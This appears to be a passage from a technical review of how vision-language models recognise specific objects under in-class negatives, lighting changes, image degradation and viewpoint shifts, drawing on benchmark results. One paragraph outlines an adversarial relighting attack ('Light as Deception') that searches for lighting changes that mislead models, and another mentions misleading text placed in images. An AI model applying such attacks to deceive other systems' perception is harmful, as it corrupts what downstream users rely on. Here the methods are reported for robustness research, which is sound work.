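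The choice of negatives strongly affects the scores. On GOT-10K, where the negatives showed objects of other kinds, the prompted 8B model reached 0.967 with one reference, slightly above IPLoc-ID (0.943). VFM, a detector that learns a category from a few examples, scored 0.942 there but only 0.656 on LaSOT. It could recognise a cat but could not tell which cat it was. A test without negatives from the same class can therefore give a high score to a system that cannot recognise individual objects.

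Even the in-class results probably overstate how well IPLoc-ID recognises individual objects. Nakamura and Hong take N + 1 frames at equal intervals from one video, use the first N as references and use the last as the positive test image. The object may turn or move away from the camera between frames, but the test doesn't include changes as large as a chair photographed at noon and again by lamplight, or a dog photographed years apart. The negative test image comes from a different video, usually with a different background, so a model could get many answers right by checking whether the scene matches, without comparing the objects. To rule this out, the test would need negative frames from the target's own video in which the target is out of view.

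The F1 scores also don't depend on where the box is. The 8B version of IPLoc has an average overlap of only 0.429 on VastTrack with one reference, yet its F1 is the same as that of a model that answers "yes" to every image. A "yes" on a positive image evidently counts as correct even if the box is around the wrong object.

### Teaching a model one user's objects

Other researchers have tried to teach VLMs about a particular user's belongings, friends or pets from a few photographs, a task they call personalization. MyVLM does this with a separate small classifier, or concept head, for each object. CLIP turns the whole image into a vector, and the concept head uses this vector to decide whether the target is present, without input from the language model. If the target is present, the system adds a learned vector to the visual tokens, which leads the language model to mention the target by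 name.

Alaluf and colleagues trained each head on four images of the target and 150 of similar objects, such as other dogs if the target was a dog. On new images of 29 objects, the heads recognised the target in 226 of 234 positive images (96.6%) and rejected 95,724 of 105,328 negative ones (90.9%). The second figure is specificity, although Alaluf and colleagues call it precision, which is the share of yes answers that are correct. The heads wrongly said yes to the other 9,604 negatives, so only 226 of their 9,830 yes answers were correct, a precision of 2.3%. Precision was this low because the test had about 450 negatives for every positive. Someone searching thousands of photographs for one mug would face a similar ratio.

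Yo'LLaVA uses the VLM itself to recognise the target. Nguyen and colleagues add a new word for the target to the model's vocabulary, along with 16 learned vectors in place of a written description, and leave nearly all of the model's original weights unchanged. They explain that a model trained only on images of the target can learn to answer yes to everything. Adding random negatives prevents this, but the model may still mistake every yellow stuffed animal for the user's yellow stuffed dog. Nguyen and colleagues therefore used CLIP to find about 100 similar negatives for each target and added them to about 100 random ones. Adding the similar images raised the average of positive and negative accuracy from 75.4% to 91.4%.

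*Concept-as-Tree* (2025) reports that Yo'LLaVA's recognition became much worse when it was trained on similar images without random, easy negatives. IPLoc-ID was trained only on negatives from the target's class, yet it still rejected objects of other kinds on GOT-10K. This may be because Yo'LLaVA has to learn each target from a handful of images, whereas IPLoc-ID learns a general way of comparing objects. Learning each target separately is also resource-intensive, and *MMPB* (2025) lists the large sets of negative images among Yo'LLaVA's drawbacks.

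Nguyen and colleagues tested Yo'LLaVA on 40 subjects (people, pets, landmarks, objects and fictional characters), using images of the other 39 as negatives for each one. It missed the target in 5.1% of the positive images and falsely reported it in 10.2% of the negative ones. GPT-4V, with five reference images in its prompt, missed 14.9% and falsely reported 0.2%. Yo'LLaVA made more false reports and fewer misses than GPT-4V, although their average accuracies were almost the same (92.4% and 92.5%). Most of the negative images showed a completely different kind of thing from the target, so GPT-4V's low rate of false reports is consistent with its mistake with the cups.

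### Comparing objects instead of scenes

PeKit, which Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2025), in *Personalization Toolkit*, developed at Toyota Motor Europe, needs no training for a new target. A segmentation network first traces the target's outline in each reference image. DINOv2, a vision encoder, turns the image into patch vectors, and PeKit averages those inside the outline and stores the result. In the test image, a detector proposes boxes around anything that might be an object, and PeKit computes an average vector for each box in the same way. It then looks for the best match and accepts it if

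max cos(e_k, o_i) > 0.75

where e_k is the stored vector from reference image k, o_i is the vector for proposed box i, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If there is a match, PeKit draws a coloured box around the object and tells the VLM its name. IPLoc also picks the best candidate, but PeKit's threshold allows even the best candidate to fail.

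Seifi and colleagues compared PeKit with MyVLM and Yo'LLaVA on frames from videos of 14 targets, including a work chair, a car and a puppy. They used three kinds of negatives: frames showing the other targets, frames from the target's own videos where the target was out of view, and AI-generated images of lookalikes. The table gives the error rates.

| Method | False denials | False affirmations, other targets | False affirmations, own video with target out of view | False affirmations, lookalikes |
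|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyVLM | 11.9% | 85.4% | 95.3% | 45.8% |
| Yo'LLaVA | 12.9% | 15.6% | 38.1% | 38.6% |
| PeKit | 31.0% | 0.1% | 4.0% | 40.7% |

MyVLM answered yes to most of the real video frames, whether or not they showed the target. It did so more often when the frames showed the target's usual surroundings without the target (95.3%) than when the target was visible (88.1%). Its concept heads apparently learned to recognise the scene, which is plausible because the CLIP vector describes the whole image and the reference frames show the target in similar surroundings. The false affirmation rate in MyVLM's own tests was much lower, at 9.1%, but the negatives in those tests didn't include the target's surroundings without the target. The reference frames were also harder in the video test, as some showed the target far away, partly hidden or in poor light. The figures for MyVLM and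 Yo'LLaVA come from the developers of a competing method, so they may not show either system at its best, but the difference between 95.3% and 4.0% is too large to dismiss.

PeKit makes fewer false affirmations because it leaves most of the background out of the comparison, so an empty corner of the right room no longer counts as evidence for the chair. The exact outline seems to matter less than restricting the comparison to the object. When Seifi and colleagues used a box around the target in the reference images instead of an exact outline, the share of negatives that PeKit rejected on the MyVLM and Yo'LLaVA datasets changed by only 0.2 percentage points. The outline mainly reduced missed targets, from 5.7% to 2.4% on the MyVLM images. Replacing DINOv2 with CLIP also had a small effect on false affirmations, but it raised missed targets on the Yo'LLaVA images from 9.0% to 21.7%.

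PeKit is no better than Yo'LLaVA at rejecting lookalikes. It accepted about four in ten, and with only ten lookalike images per target, the small differences between the methods mean little. Comparing objects instead of scenes stops a method from reporting the target in a room where it is absent, but the method can still mistake a nearly identical mug for the target.

However, PeKit missed 31.0% of the visible targets, compared with about 12% to 13% for the other two methods. It did worse when it had to find two targets in the same image, such as a person and that person's bag. PeKit found both in 45.4% of the images that contained them, while Yo'LLaVA found both in 83.6%. But Yo'LLaVA also wrongly reported 75.0% of the pairs that were not there, compared with 0.2% for PeKit.

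Lowering the threshold would recover some missed targets but produce more false affirmations. When Seifi and colleagues set a separate threshold for each target on the Yo'LLaVA images, missed targets fell from 9.0% to 7.5%, but precision also fell, from 74.8% to 66%. They give the example of someone looking for lost keys, who may prefer to see several candidates and pick out the right ones. A high threshold makes more sense for a robot that has to fetch a particular cup.

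However, the threshold can't make up for poor features. A small object covers only a few of DINOv2's 14-pixel patches, so its vector may capture little more than its colour or category. Another object of the same kind can then be mistaken for the target.

In *Ego*, Seifi, Gardier and colleagues (2026) prompt the VLM to describe the target in a reference image, store the visual tokens that receive the most attention during the description, and later add these tokens to the model's input along with the test image. The VLM then determines whether the target is present, without separate segmentation and matching. Because earlier studies had used different datasets, splits and measures, they reran the methods they compared under the same conditions. They left out MyVLM and Yo'LLaVA because both need training for every new target and had done worse in earlier comparisons.

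## Changes in lighting and image quality

The same chair produces very different pixels at noon and at dusk, because a camera records only the light that reaches it. Blur, sensor noise and file compression change the pixels further. These changes can hide the details that identify the chair or add patches that look like something else.

### What changes in the pixels

Dimming the light reduces the brightness of every surface by the same factor. A chair that was twice as bright as the wall is still twice as bright, so a perfect camera would lose nothing. Real cameras lose detail through rounding, which merges similar shades, and through noise. Photons arrive at random, and the count in a pixel that receives λ photons on average typically varies by about √λ. With 10,000 photons, the signal is 100 times as large as this variation. At the darkest level that Park and colleagues used in DarkQA,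 about 20 photons would remain, and the signal would be only about 4.4 times as large as the variation. The sensor's electronics add more noise, some of it as horizontal bands.

Too much light destroys detail as well. Pixels have a maximum value, so a white mug in front of a sunlit window may merge with it into one uniform white area. Darkening the picture later does not bring back the mug's outline.

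A colour cast multiplies the red, green and blue values by different amounts. Under blue light, a red stool has little red light to reflect and looks nearly black, while a grey chair looks blue. A model searching for a blue office chair could therefore accept the grey chair under blue light, or reject the correct chair under a different lamp.

Shadows and highlights affect only part of the image. A shadow hides what lies in it and adds edges, and a polished floor can reflect a chair so that it looks like a second one. Gemini 3 Flash made a mistake of this kind in the EyeQ study, where it mistook bright windows and a lit fridge for monitors. Shadows, reflections and colour casts can therefore create something that resembles a target as well as erase real ones, whereas darkness, overexposure and noise mostly erase them.

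### Finding objects in the dark

The DarkQA results fit this pattern. At the darkest level, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B missed most of the objects that were present but rarely reported absent ones. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, its accuracy would be about 53%, compared with 50% for a model that always answers no. Darkness alone lowered the accuracy of the VLMs that Park and colleagues tested, and adding sensor noise to the same images lowered it further.

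On questions with more than two possible answers, the same model defaulted to one of them. It answered "living room" for 67.0% of the rooms, although only 32.4% were living rooms, and "black" to 87.7% of the colour questions, although only 15.0% of the objects were black. "No" may be a similar default for questions about whether an object is present. At the darkest level, some VLMs did worse than GPT-4 did without any image, perhaps because they mistook the darkness for the object's colour.

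In *SynDORBench*, Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 VLMs with at most about 8 billion parameters each. They rendered outdoor scenes, each containing one person 5.4, 10.8 or 23 metres from the camera, and asked the models whether a person was visible. In some of the midnight images, the person was too dark for a human to make out, so the correct answer was no. Human annotators labelled whether the person was visible in 2,000 images, and a classifier that matched human labels about 90% of the time labelled the rest.

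Yee and colleagues report accuracy and macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for yes and no answers. The two error rates can be calculated from these scores and the share of images whose correct answer is no. SmolVLM2-500M's scores on the night images at 23 metres match those of a model that always answers no, so its accuracy there, about 33%, equals that share. A similar calculation gives about 6.5% at 5.4 metres. The table shows the resulting false denial rates; the night figures are estimates.

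| Model | Day, 5.4 m | Night, 5.4 m | Day, 23 m | Night, 23 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.1% | 20% | 6.2% | 36% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.0% | 24% | 0.9% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0% | 33% | 26.2% | 50–60% |

The models falsely denied that a person was present much more often at night, even when the person stood close to the camera. Some of these denials may be errors in the classifier's labels, but a 10% labelling error is unlikely to explain the whole difference. At 23 metres, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes for less than 1% of the images in which a human could not make out the person, and Gemma-3n-E4B for about 2%. Those answers are not strictly hallucinations, because the person is in the scene. Every scene in SynDORBench contains a person, so it cannot measure false affirmations.

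The published scores don't show all of this. At night, Qwen2.5-VL-7B misses more people at 23 metres than at 5.4 metres, but its macro-F1 rises from 64.2 to 75.4 because "no" is the right answer more often at 23 metres. Yee and colleagues rank Gemma-3-4B among the best models, but its accuracy at night at 5.4 metres was 92.7%, slightly below the roughly 93.5% that a model would have scored by always answering "yes".

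In ordinary photographs, darkness often occurs alongside other difficulties. *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026) describes a junction at night where most models failed to report several pedestrians on the far pavement. A turning white car also partly hid the pedestrians, so this one image cannot show how much of the failure was due to darkness.

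### Glare, blur and compression

Evidence on bright light is thinner. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, tested 16 VLMs on images of the kind a robot might encounter, with questions about where things are, what state they are in and what to do next. They distinguish over- and underexposure of the whole image from over- and underexposure of a part of it, and they have a separate category for misleading reflections. The models' average scores were:

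| Condition | Average of 16 models | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the image overexposed | 63.5 | 65.9 | 54.1 |
| Part of the image underexposed | 48.7 | 53.4 | 46.6 |
| Whole image overexposed | 45.8 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| Whole image underexposed | 44.8 | 41.8 | 44.3 |
| Misleading reflections | 36.2 | 31.1 | 31.1 |

Models scored lowest on reflections, as one would expect if creating false evidence does more harm than removing real evidence. But each condition has its own images and questions, so some of the differences may not be due to lighting. Wu and colleagues also limited every answer to 64 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that normally reason at length. Their scores do not separate false affirmations from false denials, so they do not show how often glare or a reflection makes a model report an absent object.

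Moderate darkening does much less damage than DarkQA's extreme levels. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, applied 49 kinds of distortion to images from MMBench, a general multiple-choice test. Their strongest reduction in brightness lowered nine VLMs' scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while a mild "glass blur", which makes a picture look as if seen through textured glass, lowered them by 8.1 points. This may be because models depend more on outlines than on absolute brightness, and dimming preserves outlines until noise and rounding obscure them. However, MMBench covers many skills, and its questions may require less visual detail than finding a small object does.

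Degrading the images had an even smaller effect in *SHALE* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 21 VLMs on images altered with salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), blur or JPEG compression. Average accuracy on yes/no and multiple-choice questions fell from 84.9% to 84.5%, and the share of free-form answers without a hallucination fell from 69.6% to 67.6%. Accuracy fell much further, to 60.0%, when distracting text was placed inside the image, and to 51.0% when the question began with a false statement about the image.

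SHALE's images may explain part of this robustness. An image generator produced them from short prompts such as "A toy bear in brown in front of a television", so the object in question is probably large and easy to see. POPE uses everyday photographs, which contain many small objects. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) reports that adding noise to POPE's images, or shrinking them to 112×112 pixels, lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The same model's score on SHALE's yes/no and multiple-choice questions hardly changed with noise, blur or compression (78.8% before and 78.7% after). The two studies may also have used different strengths of noise. SHALE's average covers shape, colour, counting and factual knowledge as well as presence, and Yan and colleagues do not report false affirmations and false denials separately.

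Relighting software can now change the direction and colour of the light in an existing photograph. *Light as Deception* (2025) uses it to attack vision-language models. ChatGPT suggests the light's colours and direction, a relighting model called IC-Light applies them, and the method searches for versions that mislead the models while the content of the photograph stays the same. Such an attack can show that misleading lighting exists, but not how often it would occur in an ordinary room.

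### Matching a material under different light

A model that has a reference image must also decide which differences come from the light and which from the object. *APPCON-BENCH* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) tests this for materials. It uses rendered images of single objects on a wooden surface, with 135 materials, ten shapes and six kinds of lighting. In the simplest of its five tasks, a person or model sees a reference object and two candidates, and must choose the one made of the same material as the reference. Either the lighting or the shape differs between the reference and the candidates. A second task adds more images as context, and a third also adds another wrong candidate.

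The benchmark has 3,000 trials. Seven people answered each trial, and each of 12 openly available VLMs answered it seven times. The table compares people with Qwen3.8-27B, the best model on the matching tasks.

| Task | People, new light | Qwen3.8-27B, new light | People, new shape | Qwen3.8-27B, new shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates | 77.3% | 79.9% | 83.1% | 74.1% |
| Two candidates with context | 74.4% | 76.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% |
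| Three candidates with context | 62.1% | 63.1% | 65.3% | 55.8% |

Qwen3.8-27B was slightly better than people when the light changed and clearly worse when the shape changed. Older models were much weaker, and both versions of LLaVA-1.6 performed no better than chance on the simplest task. The absolute scores are a poor measure of everyday performance because Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues left out trials they expected to be uninformative, such as those with an obviously different material.

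Adding a third candidate also makes guessing less successful, so Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues corrected for chance:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − p) / (1 − p)

Here p is the chance of guessing right, 1/2 with two candidates and 1/3 with three. The extra distractor lowered the corrected score by 0.085 for people and only slightly more, 0.099, for Qwen3.8-27B. The drop was 0.060 for people and 0.089 for the model when the light changed, and about 0.11 for both when the shape changed.

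The claim that models make good use of context is less well supported, because it rests on the 20% of trials where each model did worst without context. Scores on trials chosen this way tend to improve on a second attempt even if nothing has changed, because some of the first errors were due to chance.

These tasks test material appearance rather than object presence. The first three always include a correct candidate, so a model never has to say that the target is absent. The results still suggest that a change in lighting is not necessarily a particular weakness of recent models when the object is large and well exposed. They are most relevant to targets that differ from lookalikes mainly in their surface, such as a glossy mug among matt ones.

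In the other two tasks, the models tended to accept too many matches. When asked to pick every match from six candidates, most VLMs chose too many in 40–50% of trials, compared with 30% for people. In the other task, people and models judged whether two objects had the same material. When the material properties differed and Qwen3.8-27B had reported a difference in both gloss and metallic look, it still called the material the same in 39.5% of cases. People did so in 14%. If the same tendency carries over to whole objects, it would produce false affirmations on in-class negatives, whereas darkness mainly produces false denials.

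### Errors that outlast a bad frame

A camera on a robot or car produces a stream of images, so a dark or blurred frame is usually followed by a better one. In *DIQ-H*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025) asked whether models then correct their mistakes. In their illustration, a model mistakes a red car for a blue truck in one degraded frame and still reports a blue truck after the image clears.

DIQ-H has more than 500 video sequences and 12 kinds of degradation in three groups: optical effects such as motion blur and glare, sensor faults such as low-light noise and dead pixels, and damage from video compression. The degradation comes early, late or at intervals, and the model answers questions as the video proceeds. Persistence shows up in the recovery rate:

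recovery rate = initial mistakes with a correct final answer / all initial mistakes

GPT-4o recovered from 78.5% of its mistakes, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 75.3% and LLaVA-7B from 41.2%. LLaVA-7B's "hallucination rate" was 16.9% on clean sequences and 27.5% on degraded ones. This rate includes all wrong answers, such as false denials and wrong colours as well as invented objects. All 16 models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier.

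The bad frames may not cause the later errors. Some questions may be hard even in a clear picture, and the recovery rate does not subtract the mistakes a model would have made after an entirely clean start. The questions also form a continuing conversation, so a model may be repeating its earlier answer rather than misreading the new frame. Comparisons between models are uncertain too, because DIQ-H adjusts the strength of the degradation to each model's previous answers, so different models are tested on different images.

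Lin and colleagues also propose Uncertainty-Guided Iterative Refinement, which improves the benchmark's labels but does not help the tested models recover. A small VLM labels each image several times under slight disturbances. The method keeps a label only if the outputs agree closely enough, and otherwise tries again with different settings. This made the labels 15.3% more accurate. A direct test of persistence would show a model the same clear frame with and without the bad frames and its own earlier answers.

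## Changes in viewpoint

Moving the camera changes a chair's outline in the picture, whereas dimming the light does not. Researchers also use "change in viewpoint" to describe turning a picture on its side or giving a model two views of the same scene at once. These changes affect the visible parts of a target object differently, so a model that handles one may still fail on another.

### What happens to the visible parts

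Turning a photograph of the chair by 90° hides none of the chair and keeps the distance between any two points the same, so all the details that could identify it are still there. But the patches that reach the vision encoder change, because a vertical leg is now horizontal. A model trained mostly on upright photographs has probably seen few chairs in this orientation.

Moving the camera around the chair changes the chair's apparent shape. Suppose the camera is far away, and a point on the chair lies a distance X to the side of its centre and Z in front of it. After the camera has moved around the chair by an angle φ, the point appears at the sideways position

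x = X cos φ + Z sin φ

The two front corners of a seat 50 cm wide are at the same depth (Z), so after a move of 60° the gap between them appears to shrink to 50 × cos 60°, or 25 cm. If the seat is also 50 cm deep, a front corner and the back corner behind it started at the same sideways position but now appear 50 × sin 60°, or about 43 cm, apart, which rotating the picture could not produce.

Camera movement also hides surfaces. A flat surface disappears once the camera has moved more than 90° from directly in front of it. From behind, the chair's outline is the mirror image of its outline from the front, but almost none of the same surface is visible. The model then has to rely on features visible from both sides, such as the colour of the frame or a bent armrest.

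Two views shown together give the model more information, but it has to relate them to each other. To confirm that a chair is in the room, it only needs to detect the chair in one view. To count the chairs, it must identify which ones appear in both views. To determine which way a chair faces in the left-hand picture, it must use only that picture.

### Turning the picture

*RotBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify how far a picture had been turned, using 350 images at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The leading models of the time reliably recognised upright and upside-down pictures but struggled with 90° and 270°. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the task, it alternated between doing better at 90° and doing better at 270°. But a model can recognise a chair without identifying how far the picture has been turned, so these errors need not lead to missed objects.

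*VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (Berman and Deng, 2025) includes a task that is closer to finding a target from a reference image. Image 1 shows an object made of two to six flat geometric shapes. To make Image 2, a program moves, turns or rescales the whole object and adds unrelated shapes as distractors. In half of the pairs, the program also shifts one or more of the object's shapes relative to the others, which makes it a different object. The model must say whether the object from Image 1 appears in Image 2. The object is always complete and inside the frame, and the program avoids changes too small to notice easily.

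There are three variants. In the Standard variant, the shapes that form the object touch one another, and in the Unconnected variant they need not touch. In the Pixel-Perfect variant, the whole object is exactly as it was in Image 1, so a model could find the answer by comparing pixels.

A single human evaluator answered every Standard question correctly. No model, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. With 200 pairs, an accuracy of up to about 57% is compatible with guessing. On the other two variants, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved by 12 to 17 percentage points but remained more than 25 points below the human score.

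Rotation doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The Unconnected variant also turns and moves the object, yet the three stronger models did about as well there as on Pixel-Perfect. Berman and Deng conclude that the models examine an image less carefully when its parts form one connected object. The wording of the questions may also have contributed to the gap between Unconnected and Standard. The Unconnected question says that the whole object may have been moved, turned or rescaled, while the Standard question says only that moving one part separately makes it a different object. But the models were given one matching and one non-matching example beforehand, which should have made the rule clearer.

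In the Pixel-Perfect variant, all 11 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses longer than ten tokens were correct. This suggests that it can make the comparison but often answers without doing so, although 11 responses is a small sample and those questions may have been easier.

For the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Berman and Deng extended the evaluation to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They report that leading models still fail the benchmark, which also includes tasks on searching an image and following lines. In their conference slides, they describe the failure on connected objects as catastrophic. The results do not cover the models of late 2026. The shapes are also flat, with no hidden sides, so the task cannot show what happens when a camera moves around an object.

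### Finding the object from another camera

*Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real images from robots with several cameras. One of its eight tasks is to identify the same object in pictures from two cameras, choosing from five options. People were right 95.0% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39.5%, GPT-5 29.0%, GPT-4o 24.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 20.5%, compared with 17.8% for random choices.

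GPT-5's low score is surprising because it scored 82.4% on a related task, answering questions about the relative positions of objects in three dimensions. GPT-5-chat, the conversational version, scored only 4.9% on that task. The two were almost equal on matching objects (29.0% and 30.0%), so whatever made GPT-5 better at reasoning about positions did not help it recognise an object from another side. Feng and colleagues also gave models written descriptions of the scene, artificially generated extra views or estimates of depth, and the effects varied from model to model.

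The questions are multiple choice, so these scores don't show whether a model would deny that the target was present or accept the wrong object. The difference matters for a robot that has to find one particular chair. The robot in Shrote and colleagues' study made the cautious error of denying that the target was present, even when it had a verified picture of the target to compare.

Models have trouble with more than matching objects between pictures. *Lost in Space?* (2026) asked models to work out how a camera had moved between two pictures and gave them increasing amounts of help. Telling them which objects to compare did not significantly improve their answers. GPT-5 came close to a perfect F1 only when the prompt also described how the objects had shifted and explained that objects shift in the opposite direction to the camera, at which point it could find the answer from the text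 alone. Working out the camera's movement is harder than deciding whether a chair is present, but a model that can't do it will struggle to predict where the chair should appear next.

### Combining two views of one scene

With two views of the same room, some objects appear in both and some in only one. If S₁ and S₂ are the sets of chairs visible in each view, the number of different chairs is

|S₁ ∪ S₂| = |S₁| + |S₂| − |S₁ ∩ S₂|

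Suppose two views each show three chairs, and two of the chairs appear in both views. The right answer is 3 + 3 − 2, or four. A model that takes the larger of its two counts answers three, while one that adds the counts answers six.

*OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 VLMs on counting the distinct objects across two photographs of the same real scene. In some pairs, one view shows every object visible in the other, so taking the larger count gives the right answer. In "complementary" pairs, each view shows at least one object that the other doesn't, so the model has to work out which objects appear in both.

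| Model | Same objects in both views | One view shows them all | Complementary views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 69.3% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.0% | 70.7% | 34.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 72.0% | 57.3% | 14.5% |

Every model did much worse on complementary views, partly because answers are easier to guess when both views show the same objects. Without any images, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 37.5% of those questions correctly, but only 7.0% of the questions with complementary views. With these figures as the chance level, the correction for guessing used in APPCON-BENCH gives the model scores of 0.52 and 0.29, a smaller but still large gap.

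When models miscount objects across complementary views, they seem to miss objects more often than they count them twice. Suhas and colleagues also asked four of the models to count the objects in each view separately. InternVL3.5-38B's answer for the two views together matched the larger of its separate counts in 51% of cases and their sum in 11%. Adding views didn't reliably improve accuracy. When the researchers showed the same objects in up to six views, all four models were most accurate with fewer than six.

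In another of their tests, an image editor adds an object to one of two views of a scene. The views contradict each other if the second one shows the same spot without the object, but not if the spot is out of sight. All 12 models scored between 47.0% and 55.7% at telling these cases apart, close to the 50% expected from guessing. LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B and Phi-4-multimodal called every pair consistent. GPT-5.5 scored only 54.3%, although it was right on 92.7% of questions about which of two objects was closer to a third.

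A robot that compares an old view of a room with a new one needs to tell which parts of the room appear in both. If a chair is missing from the new view, someone may have taken it away, or it may just be outside the frame. Models that can't identify the shared parts have no visual basis for choosing between these explanations.

*CrossView* (2026) found similar weaknesses with synchronised cameras in driving, surveillance and robotics. Counting across views and choosing the camera with the most useful view were among the hardest tasks.

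### Details from the wrong person or view

A model can also mix up details from different people or views. *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this error. In a cross-instance hallucination, the model is asked about one person or object but gives a detail that belongs to another. In one example, a person in a white top is pointing at flowers and a person in a black top is holding a watering can. Asked what the person in the white top is doing, the model answers "holding a watering can". In a cross-view hallucination, the model describes the right object but takes the detail from the wrong view. Asked which way the watering can points in view 1, the model answers "upward", which is true only in view 2. In view 1, the can points to the left.

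The MVH-Bench benchmark has 4,800 questions about pairs of images from synchronised videos of people doing everyday activities. Many pairs combine a first-person view, from a camera worn by one of the people, with a third-person view of the scene. Others combine two views of the same type. GPT-4o extracted descriptions of people and objects from the images, and a program turned these into questions. Human annotators then discarded about 96% of the questions and edited around 70% of those they kept.

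The questions include 3,200 yes/no questions in groups of four. For the people in the example, the four questions would be whether the person in white is pointing at flowers, whether that person is holding a watering can, and the same two questions about the person in black. Two of the answers are yes and two are no. The two questions about one person form a pair, and all four form a quadruplet. In the cross-view groups, the questions are about the same object in each of the two views. The table gives the yes/no results in per cent. Chance is again 50% for single questions, 25% for pairs and 6.25% for quadruplets.

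| Model | Cross-instance accuracy | Cross-instance pair | Cross-instance quadruplet | Cross-view accuracy | Cross-view pair | Cross-view quadruplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 52.4 | 32.0 | 68.9 | 46.5 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4 | 39.7 | 14.9 | 71.0 | 51.2 | 28.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4 | 36.9 | 13.6 | 69.3 | 49.4 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.1 | 41.3 | 16.3 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 22.0 |
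| GPT-5.5 | 69.1 | 45.8 | 23.1 | 76.6 | 59.2 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.1 | 57.9 | 35.6 | 81.5 | 69.6 | 49.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0 | 59.4 | 38.6 | 77.1 | 70.0 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.5 | 53.2 | 28.3 | 70.8 | 52.9 | 29.2 |

The newer models in the lower half are mostly better, especially at distinguishing between the views. But GPT-5.5 did worse than the much older GPT-4o on the cross-instance questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest cross-view quadruplet accuracy, but it still got at least one answer wrong in almost half the groups.

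Each false description in MVH-Bench matches something in the images. For example, someone is holding a watering can, and it does point upward in one of the views. A model that wrongly answers yes has therefore probably detected a real detail and attached it to the wrong person or view. Park, Lee and colleagues checked this by replacing the false descriptions with ones that matched nothing in either image. Scores rose substantially, and a smaller share of the remaining errors were wrong yes answers. If the models had been inventing details from prior expectations, replacing the descriptions should have made less difference.

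These errors are not object hallucinations in the strict sense, and tests for invented objects can miss them. On POPE, one such test, InternVL3-8B scored higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B (89.6% against 86.8%), but its cross-view quadruplet accuracy was only 1.8%, well below chance.

However, interference from other details can't explain all the errors. The correct answer is yes for half of the yes/no questions, so each model's rates of wrong yes and wrong no answers follow from its accuracy and the share of its errors that were wrong yes answers.

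| Model | Cross-instance: false descriptions accepted | Cross-instance: true descriptions rejected | Cross-view: false descriptions accepted | Cross-view: true descriptions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 16% | 46% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 34% | 24% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 47% | 22% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33% | 39% | 36% | 29% |

Park, Lee and colleagues describe most models as tending to answer yes. That fits GPT-4o, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often rejected true descriptions. It may have compared the description with the wrong person or missed the detail altogether. The replacement test changed only the questions whose answer is no, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

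The form of the question also matters. The remaining 1,600 questions are multiple choice, with a true description, a false one taken from the other person or view, and "neither". When GPT-4o was wrong on the cross-instance questions, it chose the false description only 22% of the time and "neither" otherwise. It readily accepted false descriptions in yes/no questions, but when it could choose "neither", most of its errors came from rejecting the true description.

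Models also confuse views when they write freely. When the researchers asked LLaVA-OneVision-7B to caption one of two views, the caption matched the requested view only 69% of the time. This measure is rough, since two views of the same scene can have nearly identical captions. The model's overall score fell when it received all the available views (an average of 4.3) instead of two.

### When the scene no longer matches the reference

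Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, studied a more specific use of reference images. They use a VLM to judge whether a robot has completed a task, so that the robot can learn by trial and error without a person scoring each attempt. The VLM, GPT-5.5 in their system, receives one picture each of the scene before the task, the completed task and the current attempt. It must answer 1 for success or 0 for failure.

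They tested the value of the references with a simulated robot arm that turns a faucet handle. The test had only 20 images. In ten of them, the robot had succeeded. In the other ten, the arm was in almost the same position as after a success, but the handle had not moved. Without reference images, the VLM was right 42% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. With them, it was right every time. (Since 42% of 20 is 8.4, the lower figure is presumably an average over several runs. The paper also calls the task closing the faucet in one place and opening it in another.)

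The references stopped helping when the arm's pose differed from the one in the picture of the completed task. On another 20 images, the VLM answered "completed" for two of the ten successes and two of the ten failures. Its answers therefore did not distinguish successes from failures, even though nothing blocked the view of the faucet.

These samples are very small, so a perfect score on 20 images is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 83%, and two out of ten with anything from about 3% to 56%. The difference between the two sets is still large enough to suggest a real effect, at least for this faucet.

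The camera did not move, so this isn't a change of viewpoint in any of the three senses, but it bears on what happens when the camera does move. When the arm's pose matched, the faucet handle was the main difference between the pictures, and the VLM used it correctly. When the arm's pose differed too, the VLM could no longer tell the relevant difference from the irrelevant one. Moving the camera changes far more of the picture than changing the arm's pose does, so it could well make this problem worse.

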